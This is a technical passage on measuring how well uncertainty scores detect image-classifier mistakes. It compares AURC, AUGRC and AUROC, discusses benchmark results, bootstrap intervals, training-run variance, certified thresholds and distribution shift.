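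The EfficientNet example also depends on using the network's probabilities without adjustment. Cattelan and Silva's tests showed that tuning the temperature corrects most of this network's poor ranking. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the AUROC of most of their classifiers, and that the worst ones closed most of their gap to the mid-ranked ones. Tuning every classifier's temperature on held-out data is therefore worthwhile before comparing them with any of these measures.

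Traub and colleagues have a different objection, which is that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. The reason is that selective risk divides by the number of accepted predictions. Suppose a mistake is more confident than a share $G$ of all predictions. The system then accepts it at every coverage $c$ from $1-G$ to 1, and its weight in AURC is

$$\int_{1-G}^{1} \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln(1-G)$$

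*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general form of this weight that works for any loss. AUGRC doesn't divide by the coverage, so the weight there is just $G$. The table gives both weights relative to the average weight of a prediction.

| The mistake is more confident than | Relative weight in AURC | Relative weight in AUGRC |
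|---|---|---|
| 50% of predictions | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% of predictions | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 99% of predictions | 4.6 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% of predictions | 6.9 | 2.0 |

In a test set of 10,000 images, a mistake on the most confident prediction has a relative weight of 9.8 in AURC. As a result, AURC can be better for a classifier that has both lower accuracy and lower AUROC. Suppose one classifier is wrong on its most and least confident predictions out of ten, and another is wrong on those with the fifth-, sixth- and seventh-highest entropy. The first has higher accuracy (80% against 70%) and higher AUROC (0.50 against 0.43), but its AURC is worse (0.303 against 0.259). Its AUGRC is better (0.100 against 0.165), because AUGRC always improves when accuracy and AUROC both improve.

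Traub and colleagues found this reversal on CIFAR-10 when they compared DeepGamblers, a training method that teaches a network to output an extra "abstain" score, with the predictive entropy of Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC. A handful of DeepGamblers' 446 mistakes caused the reversal. The most confident mistakes of both systems included images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Label errors can therefore have a large effect on AURC, even when the classifier's answer was reasonable.

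The extra weight follows from the definition of AURC, which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all levels of coverage. That error rate matters to a patient who wants to know how far to trust an accepted diagnosis. AUGRC averages over the same levels but counts mistakes per input received, which is closer to what a hospital would want to reduce. AUGRC gives little weight to low coverages, where any system accepts few mistakes because it accepts few predictions. Both measures treat all levels of coverage as equally likely, which is seldom true of a real application.

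AUGRC seems the better default for comparing classifiers when nobody knows how people will use them. It combines accuracy and AUROC, which are easy to report next to it, so readers can see where a difference comes from. If the required accuracy or coverage is known, measuring performance at that point is better than using the area under any curve. AURC remains the more common choice, and in 2025 Zhou and colleagues still called it the foremost measure for selective classification.

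### What the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues found

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC in a large benchmark that compared methods from several research fields for the first time. It covers six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, iWildCam (wildlife camera photographs), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs regrouped into broader classes) and CAMELYON (tissue samples that may contain tumours). They fixed the network design and most of the training procedure for each collection, so that differences in results would come from the uncertainty methods.

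The table gives AURC times 1,000 for convolutional networks on ordinary test images. Lower values are better. ConfidNet is an additional network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to the true class.

| Score | iWildCam | BREEDS | CAMELYON | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Entropy | 62.7 | 8.21 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 5.59 | 4.85 |
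| Dropout, MSP | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| Dropout, entropy | 53.5 | 7.89 | 6.93 | 72.4 | 5.43 | 4.82 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 53.5 | 8.19 | 7.40 | 76.9 | 5.71 | 4.91 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| DeepGamblers | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |

The main finding was that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines (MSP with or without dropout) across a realistic range of data. ConfidNet and DeepGamblers did much better than MSP on CAMELYON but much worse on iWildCam. This also held for most of the benchmark's altered test sets, such as corrupted images.

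Entropy had no general advantage over MSP. With dropout, the two scores were equal on CAMELYON, as they must be with only two classes, and MSP was better on the other five collections. The plain MSP and plain entropy results on CIFAR-100 differ widely, but they may come from different networks, because the researchers chose whether to train with dropout separately for each score. When Traub and colleagues reran the evaluation with AUGRC, both scores used networks trained without dropout, and the gap was much smaller (54.6 against 56.4, again times 1,000).

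The benchmark also contains a real case of the problem with AUROC. The original ConfidNet paper reported a higher AUROC for ConfidNet than for dropout with MSP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it has the better AURC, which takes accuracy into account, on both data sets. Dropout also has the lower (better) AUGRC, with 4.56 against 4.70 on CIFAR-10 and 53.1 against 57.5 on CIFAR-100, so its lead doesn't depend on the extra weight AURC gives to confident mistakes.

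Galil and colleagues viewed dropout less favourably. On eleven ImageNet networks, it barely changed accuracy and lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.023. However, they used entropy as the score for dropout and MSP for the plain networks, so part of the decrease in AUROC may come from the difference in scores.

Other results of the benchmark did change with the measure. In later work on AUGRC, Traub and three of the four researchers who made the benchmark found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of the 13 scores on five of the six collections. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score moved from eighth place to third, and the entropy of dropout from fifth to seventh.

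Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can distort a comparison between classifiers. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, so a probability extremely close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. The softmax then gives many predictions the same MSP, and they can't be ranked against each other. This affects confident networks most. The table shows the AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 for their convolutional network and for a vision transformer.

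| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 94.4% | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Vision transformer | 98.8% | 0.693 | 0.859 | 0.949 |

At 32 bits, rounding affected 82% of the transformer's predictions and made its ranking look much worse than the convolutional network's. At 64 bits, the transformer had the higher AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax.

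## What a finite test set can support

An AUROC measured on a test set is an estimate. Another 10,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different value, even with the same network and uncertainty score. Many published AUROC differences between uncertainty scores are 0.01 or less, so readers need to know how large this sampling error is.

### The number of mistakes limits precision

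Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right predictions, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_r - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_w\, n_r}}$$

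Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random wrong predictions both have higher uncertainty than one random right one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than two random right ones. If the scores follow exponential distributions, both depend only on $A$:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2 - A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1 + A}$$

Hanley and McNeil found that other common distributions give nearly the same standard error. The table applies the formula to Gogulapati's network and to an imaginary classifier that makes only 40 mistakes.

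| | Gogulapati's network | More accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 708 | 40 |
| Right predictions | 9,292 | 9,960 |
| AUROC | 0.923 | 0.98 |
| $Q_1 - A^2$ | 0.0051 | 0.0004 |
| $Q_2 - A^2$ | 0.0341 | 0.0097 |
| Standard error | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| AUROC ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.909 to 0.937 | 0.949 to 1.011 |

Both test sets have 10,000 images, but the second AUROC is less than half as precise. In both cases, the term with $Q_2$ makes up about 99% of the numerator or more. Dropping the other terms leaves

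$$SE \approx A \sqrt{\frac{1 - A}{(1 + A)\, n_w}}$$

which doesn't contain the number of right predictions at all. Ten times as many right predictions would leave the second standard error at 0.016. Lowering it to 0.005 would take about 390 mistakes, and at an error rate of 0.4% that means testing nearly 100,000 images.

This is because the pairs used to compute an AUROC overlap. The second classifier has 398,400 pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, but each contains one of the same 40 mistakes. If a few of those mistakes happen to be unusually confident, the rankings of thousands of pairs change together. The standard error would be only 0.0002 if the pairs were independent.

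*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a cruder rule to decide which medical prediction tasks have enough cases to be worth testing. The rule takes the standard error to be at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller class. For 40 mistakes this bound is 0.079, five times the value above, because the rule assumes the worst case, an AUROC of 0.5.

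The second interval in the table runs past 1, the highest possible AUROC. Hanley and McNeil warn that estimates near 1 have a skewed distribution, so a symmetric interval is wrong. The formula can also give intervals that are too wide for high AUROCs. *Resolving power* simulated 10,000 cases with 100 positives and an AUROC of 0.95. The formula gave an interval of 0.92 to 0.98, while the simulation gave 0.929 to 0.967.

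*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that the formula agreed closely, on 40 real data sets, with a method that uses all the individual scores. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) points out that the formula assumes no ties and can underestimate the variance. The formula is good enough for planning a test set, but resampling the scores is better for a final result.

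### Comparing two scores on the same predictions

On Gogulapati's network, entropy's AUROC was 0.0003 higher than MSP's. If the two AUROCs came from separate test sets, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{2} \times 0.007$, or about 0.01, and no gap below 0.02 would be distinguishable from noise.

They come from the same predictions, however. A test set with an unusual number of confident mistakes lowers both AUROCs, and this shared error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as

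$$\operatorname{Var}(A_1 - A_2) = \operatorname{Var}(A_1) + \operatorname{Var}(A_2) - 2 \operatorname{Cov}(A_1, A_2)$$

Hanley and McNeil cautioned in 1982 that their sample sizes for separate groups don't suit two tests on the same cases. Their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), uses the correlation between the areas to reduce the standard error. The paired bootstrap now does the same job without a formula for the covariance:

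1. Make a table with one row per test input. Each row holds the label (wrong or right) and both uncertainty scores.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute both AUROCs on the drawn rows and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

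The pairing comes from using the same drawn rows for both scores. Gogulapati did this with 2,000 resamples.

| Comparison | Difference in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minus MSP | +0.0003 | −0.00002 to +0.0007 |
| MSP, entropy and distance combined, minus MSP | −0.042 | −0.049 to −0.035 |
| Distance minus MSP | −0.101 | −0.110 to −0.091 |

The first interval is more than 50 times narrower than an unpaired one would be, because MSP and entropy rank these images almost identically. It includes zero, so entropy's lead may be noise. It also shows that any real lead on this network is probably too small to matter. Distance ranks the images quite differently from MSP, so pairing narrows the interval for distance less, but it is still less than half as wide as an unpaired one.

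The procedure also works for AURC, AUGRC or average precision. A comparison of two classifiers needs both classifiers' labels and scores in each row. AUGRC is a better measure than AUROC for this comparison.

A resample of a small test set may contain no mistakes, which leaves AUROC undefined. This happens in about 3% of resamples of the ten predictions used earlier to draw the curves. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards resamples that contain only correct predictions or only mistakes.

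Comparing many scores raises the chance that at least one difference looks real by luck. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) made 36 comparisons on each data set and used the Holm procedure to correct for this. The procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on, and stops at the first that is no longer significant.

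In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods for deep-learning based image classification*, Cattelan and Silva compare scores while holding a model's predictions fixed, so a paired test would suit their design. Over much of the risk-coverage curve, MSP of an ensemble's averaged prediction matched or beat most scores based on disagreement between members. They suggest that ensembles often do better because their predictions are better, not because their uncertainty scores are. For single networks, they found a slight advantage for MSP over entropy, and a gap that small needs a paired interval.

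### Variation between training runs

A bootstrap over test images holds the trained network fixed. It can show that one score beats another on this network, but not that the same would happen after retraining with a new random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of error. If each training run has its own test sample, the variance of a measured AUROC is

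$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A) = \sigma^2 + \bar v$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true AUROC between runs and $\bar v$ is the average variance from test-set sampling. A larger test set shrinks only $\bar v$. More training runs are the only way to average out the rest.

Ignoring $\sigma^2$ can make intervals far too narrow. Knopov and Shvai simulated two equally good training methods whose AUROCs varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. They computed 95% intervals for the difference in AUROC by resampling only the 4,000 test items. These intervals contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs were averaged. Resampling the runs as well raised this to 94–95% with five to eight runs per method, but only to about 84% with two.

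They also worked out how many runs it takes to show that two methods differ by less than a margin $\delta$. If the methods are in fact equal and the standard deviation between measured AUROCs is $s$, the number of runs per method for an 80% chance of success is about

$$n = \frac{2 s^2 (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

In a real comparison of two training methods, with two runs each, $s$ was 0.008. For a margin of 0.01, the formula gives 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for small samples. A margin of 0.005 needs 45 runs. An estimate of $s$ from four runs is very rough, so a pilot with four to six runs per method is recommended before choosing the number of runs.

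That comparison was about detecting unfamiliar images, so we can't apply its $s$ to misclassification detection, where the mistakes also change somewhat with every new run.

The relative size of training-run variation and test-set sampling error varies a lot. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs of a language model was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that accuracy differences between training runs of image classifiers mostly didn't carry over to other test images. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 in the same way, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when he split the test set in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than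 average on the other.

So those networks hardly differed in true accuracy. Each misclassified different borderline images, and picking the one with the best test score would not have improved accuracy on new images. Jordan found real differences between runs when training was short or unstable, and when the test data differed from the training data. His results are for accuracy, and AUROC could behave differently.

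A practical way to compare scores is to train several networks, compute the paired difference on each, and report all the differences. A lead of 0.002 that appears in nine out of ten networks is better evidence than a lead of 0.005 in only one network.

### How many labels it takes to choose a score

Even with one network and one fixed set of images, finding the best score can require most of the labels. Kuboyama tested this in September 2026 on ten pretrained networks, five designs for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network, the test determined whether MSP, entropy or the softmax margin had the lowest AUGRC on 10,000 test images. The procedure revealed one label at a time, starting with the images that the scores ranked most differently, and stopped when the remaining labels could not change the result.

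Choosing the best score took between 68% and 91% of the labels, and each score had the best AUGRC on at least one network. Accepting any score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best lowered the requirement to between 50% and 67%. The table shows four of the ten networks. The "minimum" is the smallest set of labels that would have settled the choice, and it can be identified only after seeing all the labels.

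| Network | Data set | Minimum | Exact winner | Within 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 45% | 91% | 60% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 88% | 54% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 34% | 68% | 57% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 67% | 79% | 50% |

These numbers may seem surprising, because all three scores judge the same predictions. When the aim is to find the most accurate classifier, an input for which all candidates predict the same class can be ignored, since they are all right or all wrong. With AUGRC, a mistake also counts for more the earlier the system accepts it. On $n$ inputs, a mistake with $r$ inputs accepted before it adds

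$$\frac{n - r - \frac{1}{2}}{n^2}$$

Suppose there are only two inputs, and two scores accept them in opposite orders. If the first input is the mistake, the score that accepts it first has an AUGRC of 0.375 and the other has 0.125. If the second input is the mistake, these values swap. Which score is better therefore depends entirely on the labels, since the predictions are the same in both cases.

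Kuboyama also compared decision trees and logistic regressions that used different features, in 108 sets of candidates. Labels for the inputs on which the candidates disagreed were always enough to find the most accurate candidate, but never enough to find the one with the lowest AUGRC.

The label counts are high partly because the scores are so close. On 10,000 images, an AUGRC difference of 0.0005 equals moving 500 mistakes by 100 places each. Kuboyama's procedure also requires certainty about which score wins on one particular set of images. A statistical comparison could use a random sample with fewer labels, but Gogulapati's interval for the difference between entropy and MSP included zero even with all 10,000. Knowing which score wins on one test set also doesn't show that it would win on new images.

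### From a ranking to a threshold

A user who wants at most 5% of accepted predictions to be wrong needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. If the user picks the loosest threshold that meets this target on some labelled data, the error rate on new data may exceed 5%, because the measured error rate is partly chance and this choice favours thresholds whose measured rate happens to be low.

The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for luck at a single threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts $m$ labelled inputs and $k$ of them are mistakes. The upper bound $U$ is the error rate at which seeing $k$ or fewer mistakes would have a probability of only $\delta$:

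$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} U^j (1-U)^{m-j} = \delta$$

Any higher error rate would make the observed count even less likely. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the $m$ accepted inputs, the equation for the upper bound reduces to $U = 1 - \delta^{1/m}$. At $\delta = 0.05$, a threshold that accepts 59 inputs, all classified correctly, has an upper bound on its error rate of just under 5%.

Trying more thresholds raises the chance that at least one bound is too low. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which keeps this chance at or below 5%, even when all the thresholds are evaluated on the same data.

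Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment applied both steps to CIFAR-10 and kept the data for each purpose separate.

| Images | Use |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | Training the network |
| 2,000 | Choosing the best training epoch |
| 1,000 | Finding the typical features of each class |
| 1,000 | Fitting combined scores and listing candidate thresholds |
| 1,000 | Calibration, meaning the computation of the bounds |
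| 10,000 | Final test |

Five scores, up to 21 thresholds for each and three calibration sizes gave a family of 315 rules, so each bound used $\delta = 0.05/315$. For each score and calibration size, Gogulapati considered the rules with a bound of at most 5% and picked the one that accepted the most calibration images. The table shows the results for entropy.

| Calibration images | Accepted | Mistakes among them | Upper bound | Test coverage | Test error rate |
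|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 178 | 0 | 4.80% | 70.84% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 401 | 4 | 4.22% | 80.56% | 1.30% |
| 1,000 | 846 | 15 | 4.03% | 84.82% | 2.05% |

With 1,000 calibration images, entropy accepted 84.82% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%, and MSP's results were almost identical. More calibration data tightened the bounds, which allowed looser thresholds.

The correction raises the minimum number of images that a threshold must accept without a mistake to meet the 5% target from 59 to 171. The smallest calibration set was therefore barely enough for entropy and too small for distance. Distance has more mistakes among the images it ranks as most reliable, so it yielded no certified threshold with 250 or 500 images.

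The test error rates are well below 5% because the bounds are conservative. Without the correction, the bound for 15 mistakes among 846 images would be about 2.7%. Fewer candidate rules, fixed in advance, would therefore allow higher coverage.

Cruder bounds are even looser. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) allows for sampling noise with Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin depends on the number of inputs but not on how rare mistakes are. In its standard one-sided form, the inequality would raise the bound for 178 images without a mistake from 4.8% to 15.7%.

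Gogulapati's guarantee applies to the average error rate on future images from the same source as the calibration images, not to any single image. The experiment used one network, one data set, one training seed and only clean images, so the coverage figures may not hold for other classifiers. The method still applies to them, provided nobody uses the calibration labels to train the network or design the score.

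### What to report

A report on misclassification detection should state:

- the accuracy of the model that made the predictions, and the number of mistakes in the test set
- whether wrong or right predictions are the positive class
- the exact uncertainty score, including any temperature and how an ensemble's outputs were combined
- both curves, with their areas and the method used to compute them
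- intervals, paired where scores share predictions, and the number of training runs behind them
- which data set determined the threshold, if there is one

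## Confident mistakes and changed data

If a ten-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 for a photograph of a dog, the entropy is at most about 0.01 nats. A correct prediction with the same probabilities has the same entropy. A threshold low enough to flag the mistake also flags every correct prediction with higher entropy, which may be most of the network's correct predictions if it is confident.

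Corbière objects to entropy because it is the same for a correct prediction with probabilities (0.65, 0.35) as for a wrong one with (0.35, 0.65). MSP, the margins and DOCTOR have the same weakness. MSP, for example, is 0.65 for both predictions. No score computed only from the probabilities can separate two predictions whose probabilities are identical.

### Confident mistakes on the two curves

Suppose that 10% of a classifier's mistakes are so confident that their entropies look like those of random correct predictions. Flagging half of the correct predictions then catches about half of these mistakes. Once the detector has caught all the other mistakes, the rest of the ROC curve is a straight line:

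$$TPR = 0.9 + 0.1 \times FPR$$

The table assumes a 5% error rate and a detector that catches all the other mistakes by the time it has flagged 10% of the correct predictions.

| Correct predictions flagged | Mistakes caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.05 |

When some mistakes are confident, the ROC curve rises steeply and then slowly approaches full recall, while precision falls to the error rate. AUROC hardly shows the problem. If it is 0.98 for 90% of the mistakes and 0.5, or chance level, for the confident 10%, the overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.93, which still counts as excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. The right-hand end of both curves is more informative for anyone who needs to catch nearly every mistake.

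Gogulapati's network is a real but milder case. Eight of its 708 mistakes are in the more confident half of the test set, so precision at full recall is at most 708/5,008, or about 14%.

### Wrong test labels

If an image is mislabeled in the test set, a correct prediction counts as an error, often a very confident one. Some of the confident errors that Traub and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 were of this kind.

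Wrong labels lower the measured AUROC more when the classifier is accurate. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 10,000 images and its entropy has an AUROC of 0.98. If 50 random images have wrong labels, about a third of the apparent mistakes are correct predictions, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.82. For a network with 1,000 real mistakes, 50 wrong labels would lower it only to 0.96. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because label errors tend to fall on ambiguous images, where entropy is often higher.

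A sensible check is to have people relabel the apparent mistakes with the lowest entropy, without telling them which class the network chose. They should also relabel a sample of the apparently correct predictions. Otherwise the corrections can only remove mistakes, which makes the detector look better than it is.

Label errors matter especially in medicine. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a large collection of chest X-rays labeled by software that reads radiologists' reports. They think some of their networks' apparent false alarms are real findings missing from the labels.

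### Predicting the probability of the true class

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed the probability that the network gives to the true class as an ideal score for exposing confident mistakes. This score equals MSP when the prediction is correct and is at most one minus MSP when it is wrong, so a very confident mistake gets a very low score. If the score is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, because some other class must have a probability above $1/K$.

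Computing this score requires the true class, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. A second network, ConfidNet, therefore estimates the score from the features just before the classifier's output layer. It passes them through five layers of its own and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between that number and the true-class probability on the training images. A second training stage also adjusts ConfidNet's own copy of the classifier's feature layers. The original classifier never changes, so ConfidNet and MSP are evaluated on the same mistakes.

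The table gives averages over five runs from Corbière's thesis. Each cell shows AUPR-Error, then AUROC. Dropout can change some predictions, so its column is only roughly comparable to the others.

| Data set | MSP | Dropout, entropy | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.473 / 0.973 | 0.410 / 0.971 | 0.597 / 0.979 |
| SVHN | 0.462 / 0.929 | 0.452 / 0.928 | 0.486 / 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.484 / 0.912 | 0.481 / 0.907 | 0.537 / 0.921 |
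| CIFAR-100 | 0.713 / 0.859 | 0.719 / 0.867 | 0.736 / 0.872 |

ConfidNet has the best result in every row, but it still accepts most of the confident mistakes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct CIFAR-10 predictions, MSP also accepts 49% of the mistakes and ConfidNet 45%. In one SVHN example, the classifier classified a 3 as a 9 with an MSP of 0.93. ConfidNet gave the prediction 0.74, when the value should have been near zero.

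The main difficulty is that an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on its own training images, which leaves few to learn from. Using held-out images instead doesn't necessarily help. On MNIST, training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data lowered its AUPR-Error from 0.573 to 0.334, well below MSP's, because the held-out set contained so few errors. On CIFAR-100, training on held-out images made almost no difference, even though the classifier was right on 96% of the training images and only 66% of the held-out ones.

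Corbière also compared ConfidNet with the MSP of a two-network ensemble, which takes about as much compute to run. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had a much higher AUPR-Error (0.540 against 0.488) but almost the same AUROC (0.924 against 0.923). The two systems make different mistakes, so neither metric shows which is better to deploy. In the later benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, ConfidNet did much worse than MSP on wildlife photographs, so its advantage isn't dependable.

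### Learning which classes go with errors

Entropy treats all classes alike. A prediction of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" has the same entropy as one of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "truck", even if the network often confuses cats with dogs and never with trucks. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, proposed a score that can tell them apart:

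$$s = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

The weight $d_{ij}$ is zero when $i = j$. If all the other weights are 1, the score is DOCTOR. Dadalto and colleagues instead learn them from held-out predictions that they know to be right or wrong. Up to a constant factor, the best weights for their training objective are

$$d_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda\, \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}}(p_i p_j) - (1-\lambda) \operatorname{mean}_{\text{right}}(p_i p_j)\Big)$$

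where $\lambda$ sets the balance between wrong and right predictions. A pair of classes gets a high weight if the network tends to split its probability between them when it is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the cat–dog pair gets a high weight. If that weight were 1 and the cat–truck weight 0.1, the two predictions above would score 0.18 and 0.018.

If the network assigns all the probability to one class, every product $p_i p_j$ of two different classes is zero, so the score is zero whatever the weights are. The method can detect a mistake only if the network assigns some probability to an informative second class.

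The next table shows the percentage of mistakes accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions, for networks with ordinary training. Lower is better. ODIN is MSP with a tuned temperature and a small, tuned change to the input image. DOCTOR and the learned score had the same kind of tuning.

| Network and data | MSP | ODIN | DOCTOR | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
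| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 |

Much of the improvement over MSP seems to come from tuning rather than the learned weights. In a separate test without tuning, DOCTOR did slightly better than the learned score on all four of these combinations. On ImageNet, the learned score did much better (51.7% against 76.0%), but temperature scaling alone brought DOCTOR to 55.4%. Dadalto and colleagues report that the methods had similar AUROCs, so the choice of method matters mainly near this operating point.

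### Adding distance in feature space

A classifier's internal features contain information that MSP doesn't capture. One vision transformer represents each image with 768 features, but MSP is a single number, so small changes to the features affect it along only one of 768 independent directions. An image's features may therefore be unusual in ways that leave the network's confidence high.

Measuring how unusual the features are doesn't solve the problem alone. In Gogulapati's experiment, adding a distance to MSP and entropy made the ranking worse. *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, published in October 2026, offers an explanation: ordinary distances mostly measure how well the image fits its predicted class, which MSP already reflects. Its method, CANARY, tries to isolate the part of the distance that MSP doesn't reflect.

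1. Take the features of correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove them. What remains is the residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and MSP into numbers between 0 and 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. A low number means that the value is unusual for a correct prediction.
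4. Combine the two numbers, $s_r$ for the residual and $s_m$ for MSP, into a confidence score:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ comes from unaltered validation images. It was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the ImageNet networks, so MSP always dominated.

The tests used five ImageNet networks and 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images for each. CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as MSP's in 379 of the 385 cases and at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. But the gains were small. The average AUROC rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4 and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. CANARY helped most where MSP was a poor detector on unaltered images. For example, of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one with the weaker MSP gained 0.0042 and the other gained 0.0008.

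CANARY seems a safe addition for someone who can store the training features, but it doesn't detect a mistake when the image looks typical of the wrong class. Such an image has a normal residual and a high MSP, so neither part of the score indicates an error.

### Corrupted and unusual images

The same tests show how well scores based only on a network's outputs work under distribution shift. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard for image networks to classify, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

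One of the scores, GEN, is a generalized entropy that sums $p_k^\gamma (1-p_k)^\gamma$ over the most likely classes. Because $\gamma$ is well below 1, small probabilities have more influence on GEN than on Shannon entropy. The table shows AUROCs for two networks.

| Score | ResNet-50, noise | ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | ViT-B/16, noise | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-A | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-R |
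|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.852 | 0.554 | 0.824 | 0.858 | 0.684 | 0.827 |
| DOCTOR | 0.852 | 0.558 | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.682 | 0.828 |
| GEN | 0.842 | 0.568 | 0.829 | 0.802 | 0.650 | 0.823 |
| Energy | 0.813 | 0.517 | 0.791 | 0.780 | 0.614 | 0.804 |
| CANARY | 0.852 | 0.556 | 0.831 | 0.858 | 0.687 | 0.829 |

ResNet-50's MSP has an AUROC of 0.876 on unaltered images. Noise lowers it only slightly, to 0.85, but on ImageNet-A it is 0.55, barely better than chance. ImageNet-A is particularly hard for this network because it was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. ViT-B/16 reaches 0.68 on ImageNet-A, still far below its AUROC on noisy images.

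GEN is slightly better than MSP for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, but much worse for ViT-B/16 on noisy images. This fits the earlier ImageNet results, in which scores that depend on unlikely classes did badly on some networks. The tests didn't include Shannon entropy, and GEN's results are an imperfect guide to how entropy would do, because GEN gives unlikely classes even more weight than entropy does.

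A system can become less safe even if its AUROC stays steady. ResNet-50 misclassifies 19.6% of unaltered images, which together with its AUROC gives an AUGRC of 0.039. If noise raised the error rate to 50% but left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.852, the AUGRC would rise to 0.162. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the system would accept about four times as many mistakes.

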